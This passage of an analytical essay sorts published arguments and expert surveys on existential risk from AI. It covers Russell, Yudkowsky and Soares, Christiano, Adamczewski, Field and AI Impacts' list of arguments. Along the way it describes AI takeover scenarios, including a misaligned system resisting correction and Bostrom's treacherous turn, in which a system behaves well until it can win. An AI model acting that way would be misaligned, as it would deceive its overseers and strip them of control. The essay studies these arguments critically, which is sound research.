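Russell's *Human Compatible* is easier to classify, as an argument from misaligned power-seeking. He thinks AI research is wrong to build machines that pursue fixed objectives and to define success as achieving them. People can choose the wrong objective, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would have a reason to resist correction, since, in Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, though Russell discusses one.

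Russell's diagnosis also covers much simpler machines. An algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks may learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The objective is at fault here too, but the algorithm doesn't need to understand people or plan to gain power over them. The book also covers misuse, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. Near the end, Russell worries that people who leave everything to helpful machines may lose the ability to run their own civilisation. Better objectives wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, and might make it worse by making the machines more helpful. So the central argument belongs to one family, while the rest of the book covers several.

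In the chapter *Deceit and Power* (2025), Richard Ngo and Adam Bales also argue from misalignment, but they focus on what machine learning is likely to produce. Their argument is therefore less vulnerable to Thorstad's objection that we can infer little about the goals real systems will have from facts about most possible goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much stronger conclusion than Russell. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so the systems will end up with preferences that nobody intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people used their intelligence to invent energy-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with equally unexpected tastes would almost certainly prefer to use the Earth's resources for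 something other than keeping people alive.

They don't claim to know how a misaligned superintelligence would win. Someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict that they will lose, but not the moves. The book tells a detailed story of a takeover, but only as an illustration. The argument is therefore hard to place in any scheme that sorts by route. The superintelligence at the end looks decisive, but the argument is compatible with almost any path to it, including decades in which AI systems gradually spread through the economy.

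Yudkowsky's early work relied more on rapid self-improvement than the later book does. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023) quotes his old "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would potentially have nearly absolute physical power because it could improve itself so quickly. Yudkowsky was more hopeful then, and he founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to build safe advanced AI. The later book's conclusion is much darker, so a proponent who drops the assumption of rapid self-improvement doesn't necessarily become more moderate.

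Yudkowsky and Soares need one premise that none of the main schemes lists separately, that people won't get a second try. Researchers can learn from mistakes with AI systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work the first time on one that could. A commenter quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that these situations differ but thinks they may be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

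That is a fair reply to the general argument, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a specific reason to expect methods to stop working at that point. Bostrom's treacherous turn provides one. A misaligned system has a reason to behave well until it becomes able to win. Nothing comparable changes when a machine is moved to Australia. But this defence works only if the system has long-term goals and can tell when its situation has changed, so the premise about having only one try depends on premises about goals and awareness.

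### Proponents who combine the families

Some prominent proponents openly combine several families of argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn of both misuse by malicious people and an irreversible loss of human control. They trace much of the danger to agency, an AI system's ability to pursue goals by acting on its own, and propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. This could weaken the argument from power-seeking, but misuse might remain a risk because a terrorist could still use the explanations.

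Geoffrey Hinton also separates the danger of people misusing AI from the danger of AI taking over. In 2025, he suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming more intelligent than humans. In this proposal about AI's goals, he accepts that AI will become superintelligent and gives up hope that people could restrain it by force.

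Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, covers still more ground in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He discusses AI systems that act against people's wishes, terrorists who use AI, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and economic disruption. He takes misaligned AI seriously but rejects the view that training will inevitably make systems seek power, which he thinks treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. He is concerned about misalignment because AI systems are unpredictable and can develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Since this argument is separate from the instrumental convergence thesis, refuting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would do little to weaken his case, even though he is a proponent of misalignment risk.

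### Did proponents change their argument?

Adamczewski, who did the work while at the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks the arguments changed between 2014 and 2019. He finds three features in *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment, the assumption that AI will suddenly jump in capability, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. The assumed jump supports the claims that one system could gain a decisive advantage, that people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. If progress were gradual, less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

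Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the focus on alignment. Others dropped both and argued from misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski says that the dangers in this second group of arguments are rarely existential in scale, and that the newer arguments are generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher from the institute, criticised the older arguments at length in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected in part to a scenario he called the "brain in a box", in which the world stays much as it is until a single system with very general intelligence appears. If progress is more gradual, people will use many weaker systems first and find some of their faults. Garfinkel concluded that these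 arguments were weaker than many people thought, not that AI was safe.

According to a summary in the discussion of Adamczewski's post, dropping the jump changes which gap matters. A decisive advantage depends on the gap between the most intelligent agent and the next most intelligent one, while the gradual scenarios depend on the gap between AI systems and people. A hundred equally matched AI systems would leave no one with a decisive advantage, but people could still lose control to them as a group.

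Another reply is that, if progress is gradual, people would fix misalignment while AI systems were still weak. The same summary gives two reasons why this reply is inadequate. A fault may be obvious and still hard to fix, and a system that is "aligned enough" may be too useful to give up. Another commenter is confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but he becomes less sure the faster the takeoff is. He imagines decades of worsening accidents and bitter disagreement about what to do, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment.

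However, a change in the arguments people publish doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. One commenter on Adamczewski's post says some people in 2010 surely thought bad people with AI were the main danger, and the community may just have started to count people with that view as members. The commenter also observes that the old worry about whether an AI will keep its values when it modifies itself has nothing to do with sudden growth, whereas the supposedly newer worry about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to give them an advantage.

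Another commenter notes that a person can rely on the jump without thinking it probable. Someone who gives a sudden jump a 10% chance may still consider it the most important case to prepare for. If they then write mostly about gradual scenarios, it may be because they have turned to the remaining 90%.

Christiano's record supports this more cautious reading. In the 2014 reading group, he wrote that a decisive advantage seemed to depend on a rapid and unexpected jump, and that the abrupt changes he could imagine were not too likely. His 2019 post made this view prominent, but he already held it in 2014. Burden describes the years after *Superintelligence* as a time when people scrutinised and diversified the original assumptions, which fits the evidence better than the claim that proponents abandoned one argument for another.

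The newer arguments also reuse parts of the older ones. Christiano's second scenario relies on the idea that many different goals lead to seeking influence, a less confident version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Christiano says that none of his concerns are new. Critics might ask why new arguments are needed if the old ones were sound. One answer is that an argument can be sound for a world with a sudden jump in AI capabilities but not apply to a world without one.

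### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

Rapid self-improvement is no longer a neglected topic, now that Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI does much of the coding in their research. This does not necessarily reverse the change that Adamczewski described. As Carlsmith's list of take-off ideas shows, AI can speed up AI research without causing a sudden jump in capability or putting one group far ahead.

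In the publisher's description of *Superintelligence*, the question is whether people could build a "seed" AI and set its initial conditions so as to survive an intelligence explosion. That suggests one machine and one starting point. In 2026, several companies are using AI to speed up their research at the same time, and they sell versions of their systems to the public. People therefore see many faults in weaker systems before stronger ones exist, so the world doesn't look much like Garfinkel's "brain in a box" scenario.

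It could look more like one if self-improvement gets much faster. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rival. If research output doubles every four months, the leader has about 1.7 times its rival's output. If AI shortens the doubling time to a week and the lead stays at three months, the leader has about 8,000 times as much. Companies might also stop releasing their best systems and use them only for research, so outsiders would no longer see the weaker versions.

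Christiano wrote in 2019 that with a fast enough takeoff his expectations would start to look more like the stereotype, because AI would have less time to spread through the economy. He thought the basic problems would be the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory. Where his argument belongs therefore depends partly on how fast he expects AI to progress. If he came to expect much faster progress, his second scenario would move from power-seeking without a singularity to power-seeking with one, even if his views about goals, training and tests stayed the same.

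The renewed interest in self-improvement makes one of the older premises more relevant, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument of *Superintelligence*. The argument also needs evidence that one project will get far ahead and that its AI will have dangerous goals.

### Simplified arguments and the people they describe

The main defence of reducing these untidy texts to a few premises is that it exposes claims readers can miss in a good story. Christiano's readers, for example, may not notice that his second scenario requires many systems to become unreliable at the same time until someone writes this down as a premise and asks what would make it true. A reconstruction can also show that a weak point doesn't matter. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* finds Bostrom's appeal to surveys of AI researchers unpersuasive, but moves on quickly because his argument doesn't depend on them.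 Adamczewski adds that knowing which argument motivates people would help them decide what research to do and avoid misunderstandings with sceptics.

A simplified argument need not be complete, and Bales and colleagues don't claim that theirs is. But proponents complain that critics often treat a reconstruction as the whole case. A critic may refute the reconstruction and then say the author's worry was unfounded, though the author had other reasons for it. Readers made a similar complaint about Müller and Cannon's two-premise version. The problem is worse when the source is a conversation. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* responds to a 158-minute interview and notes that interviews are less suitable for close analysis than written articles.

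A proponent's reasons sometimes don't form a chain of premises. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano tells his audience that he will discuss many factors that make the risk worse, and that they could cut almost every single thing he says and some risk would remain. None of these factors is essential, so they aren't linked premises. They aren't quite separate arguments either, because a factor such as having too few people to check each AI system wouldn't lead to catastrophe by itself.

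To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then considers ten independent factors that each multiply the odds by 1.3. Together the factors raise the probability to about 12%. If a critic refutes one of them, the probability falls to just under 10%, whereas refuting one premise of a linked argument would defeat the whole argument. A philosopher who turned Christiano's ten factors into ten necessary premises would make his case look much more fragile than it is.

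This kind of case can be frustrating to criticise. *Varieties of doom* complains that people use the word "doom" for several interlocking outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and that this creates an illusion of agreement. When people stop believing in one outcome, they start worrying about another, so discussion rarely changes anyone's estimate. A critic who refutes the argument from an intelligence explosion may be told that the real problem is gradual disempowerment, and a critic of gradual disempowerment may be told about bioweapons.

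Proponents can legitimately move to another argument if it was already part of their case, but their estimate should still fall. In the example, someone who concedes five of the ten factors should go from about 12% to about 4%. If they stay at 12%, either the five factors never supported their estimate or they haven't taken the criticism seriously. If proponents said beforehand how much each argument contributes, critics could tell which refutations should lower the estimate and by how much.

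## What surveys and attributed lists show about the arguments people hold

Most people who build or study AI have never published an argument about existential risk. Surveys record the views of many more of them than the famous texts do, but usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, not why respondents expect one. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5%. A researcher who feared a misaligned superintelligence and one who feared a war over AI could both have given that answer.

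### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the way it happened.

In the first scenario, from *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two more, from Christiano, were the slow loss of influence to systems that pursue measurable goals and the sudden failure of systems that seek influence. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse. Respondents could also choose "other". In the results, published in 2021, the median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The *Superintelligence* scenario had received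 far more scrutiny than the rest, but these researchers as a group didn't consider it much more likely.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. But they hadn't split into rival camps. If there had been six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. It was actually between 9 and 18, depending on the option.

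Many respondents therefore seem to have taken several routes seriously, though this doesn't quite show that they accepted several arguments. Someone who gives 40% to war and 40% to misuse may find both arguments convincing, or may think only one is sound and not know which.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. This fits Adamczewski's claim that the arguments changed but doesn't establish it, because a scenario's share of the total risk can fall without anyone finding it less plausible. Suppose someone once gave that scenario a 6% chance and all other AI catastrophes 4%, so its share was 60%. If they later notice further dangers that add 10%, its share falls to 30%, though they still give it 6%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett make a similar point.

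They also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" broadly, as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Respondents may therefore have had different sets of catastrophes in mind.

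The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The closest successor may be a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. Of these, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. But someone can consider misalignment the greatest danger and still want new resources to go to more neglected problems, and one respondent said they had answered mainly according to how neglected each problem was.

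### How the options shape the answers

In the 2020 survey, the median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%. Three of the six options were about misaligned AI, so someone with no idea who divided the probability evenly would also have given them 50%. If the survey had instead offered one option for misaligned AI and separate ones for engineered pandemics, tyranny, cyberattacks, war and "other", the same person would have given misaligned AI about 17%. Respondents weren't confident in their estimates (the median was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6), so the way the survey divided the options may well have influenced some of them.

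An open-ended question avoids this problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had published AI papers, conducted in the summer of 2024. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for only 3.4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, not a potential superintelligence.

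However, the 3.4% figure doesn't measure how many researchers accept an argument for existential risk. Someone may think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. The categories also split up the families of arguments. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk, even though the team's example of an answer about existential risk was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". An answer could belong to up to three categories, so these three together cover between 4% and 8.4% of answers. Only about 4% of the people invited were in the final sample.

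Survey categories can be too broad as well as too narrow. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). MIT Sloan describes it as a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds. The experts answered anonymously in late 2025, looking five years ahead. The trade news site PPC Land reports that "dangerous capabilities" ranked highest, with a 21.5% probability of catastrophic outcomes. This category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI systems and unintended failures, so the result can't show whether the experts were more worried about misuse or power-seeking. It also isn't an estimate of existential risk, since a disaster that killed millions would leave most of humanity alive.

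### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looks for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Most were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that the answers formed two clusters.

In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

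These clusters are correlations between beliefs, so they don't divide the respondents neatly into two groups. Before reading anything about AI safety, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, since people can exaggerate a serious risk.

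Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) But people can accept an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, but none of the nine statements tested his stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

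Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on their views. A short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

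The contrast between tools and agents also mostly concerns one family of arguments, those about power-seeking. Someone who regards AI as a controllable tool can still accept the arguments from misuse, war or gradual disempowerment. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that it stems from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This view is very close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but responses to the nine statements would not have revealed it.

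### Asking what difference a premise makes

Asking people for estimates under different assumptions can also help show their reasons. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

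Much of the expected risk therefore seems to depend on what AI can do by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. Because the scenarios differ in capability as well as speed, the answers don't show whether experts fear a sudden jump or would be just as worried if AI reached the same level gradually. The question also leaves out a permanent tyranny or a loss of influence in which few people die.

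In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which resembles Carlsmith's point about warning shots. The forecasters also named likely causes of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, most often AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Those answers don't show how they expect an existential catastrophe to happen.

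### Who is quoted for which argument

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from the research group AI Impacts, names people who have discussed particular arguments favourably. The last column of the table compares each argument with the families of arguments that philosophers distinguish.

| Argument | People named | Closest family |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Power-seeking |
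| Second species | Carlsmith, Ngo, Russell, Bostrom | Power-seeking, by analogy with humans and other animals |
| Loss of control via inferiority | Christiano, Cotra, Ngo | Gradual disempowerment |
| Loss of control via speed | Carlsmith | No close match |
| Human non-alignment | Carlsmith, Grace, Alexander | Misuse, loosely |
| Catastrophic tools | Amodei, Karnofsky, Bengio | Misuse |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody | No close match |
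| Multi-agent dynamics | Hanson | Races, or gradual disempowerment |
| Large impacts | Ngo | No close match |
| Expert opinion | Nobody | No close match |

Five of the thirteen people appear more than once, and Carlsmith and Richard Ngo appear three times each. This suggests that some proponents hold several arguments, though someone can discuss an argument favourably without accepting it. The wiki version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* makes the stronger claim that these people "probably endorse" the arguments. Nathan Young, one of the compilers, gives each attribution an 80% chance of being correct, so we should expect about four of the twenty to be wrong. If these chances are independent, there is still about a 90% chance that Carlsmith accepts at least two of his three arguments.

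Readers can infer very little from a name's absence from the list. Carlsmith doesn't appear beside "competent non-aligned agents", although his report is one of the best-known defences of that kind of argument. The compilers wrote down the arguments first, then looked for people to quote, and asked forum readers for help when they struggled to find proponents. The list can therefore show that an argument has at least one likely supporter, but not how popular it is.

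AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches related claims in fourteen sources, from Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives to work from 2023. According to the mapping, the matches are inexact, and some claims are steps in an argument while others are items in a list of safety problems. Two authors whose claims are matched may therefore not accept the same premise, so the mapping is better evidence that their concerns overlap than that they agree about an argument. The sources are also not all independent, since Ngo wrote or co-wrote three of them.

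### Arguments without a family

Some of the ten arguments have no clear place in the philosophers' schemes. In "loss of control via speed", for example, AI makes events move so quickly that people have no time to make meaningful choices. This argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power, or people to first lose their economic usefulness, as they do in gradual disempowerment.

"Human non-alignment" is about people who agree on most things today but would want very different futures if they had far more power. AI Impacts imagines a utilitarian who fills the world with machines that produce pleasure, a deep ecologist who returns it to nature and a Christian who builds magnificent churches. Each might consider the others' futures a terrible loss. This resembles misuse, except that nobody intends a catastrophe, and the person who caused it might deny that it was one.

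According to the argument from black boxes, developers don't understand how their systems work, which makes unwanted effects more likely, and a powerful system's unwanted effects may be catastrophic. This could support the premise that AI systems will be misaligned, but it doesn't require them to have goals. The argument from "large impacts" is even vaguer. Its only premises are that AI will change a great deal and that large changes tend to bring large risks. One objection in the list is that producing electricity also has enormous effects, and nobody considers electricity companies an existential risk for that reason.

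"Expert opinion" treats the fact that informed people are worried as a reason to worry. Unlike the other arguments, it doesn't describe a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Relying on it can be sensible for someone who can't assess the other arguments, but it isn't independent of them. A reader already persuaded by the power-seeking argument shouldn't count the experts it persuaded as a completely separate reason.

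### Whose opinions count

Survey results also depend on who answers. In March 2026, people attending a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers in Grace's survey. Kestin and Soares report a median in the 40–60% range before the talk, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Polls of forum readers have the same problem. When readers of one forum voted on the ten arguments, the argument from expert opinion came last. Regular readers of that forum have often studied the arguments themselves, so they have less reason to rely on experts.

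The choice of respondents can also skew a survey towards particular families of argument. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that Grace's team recruited from leading AI conferences but left out those devoted to AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well be more likely to favour an argument from accumulating social harms.

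A larger, more representative survey could show which arguments researchers hold and how many hold more than one. Its results would show which arguments are sound only if researchers were good at judging them, and AI Impacts knows of no relevant group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Even if every researcher in Field's sample had known and accepted instrumental convergence, Thorstad could still ask how much power AI systems would seek.
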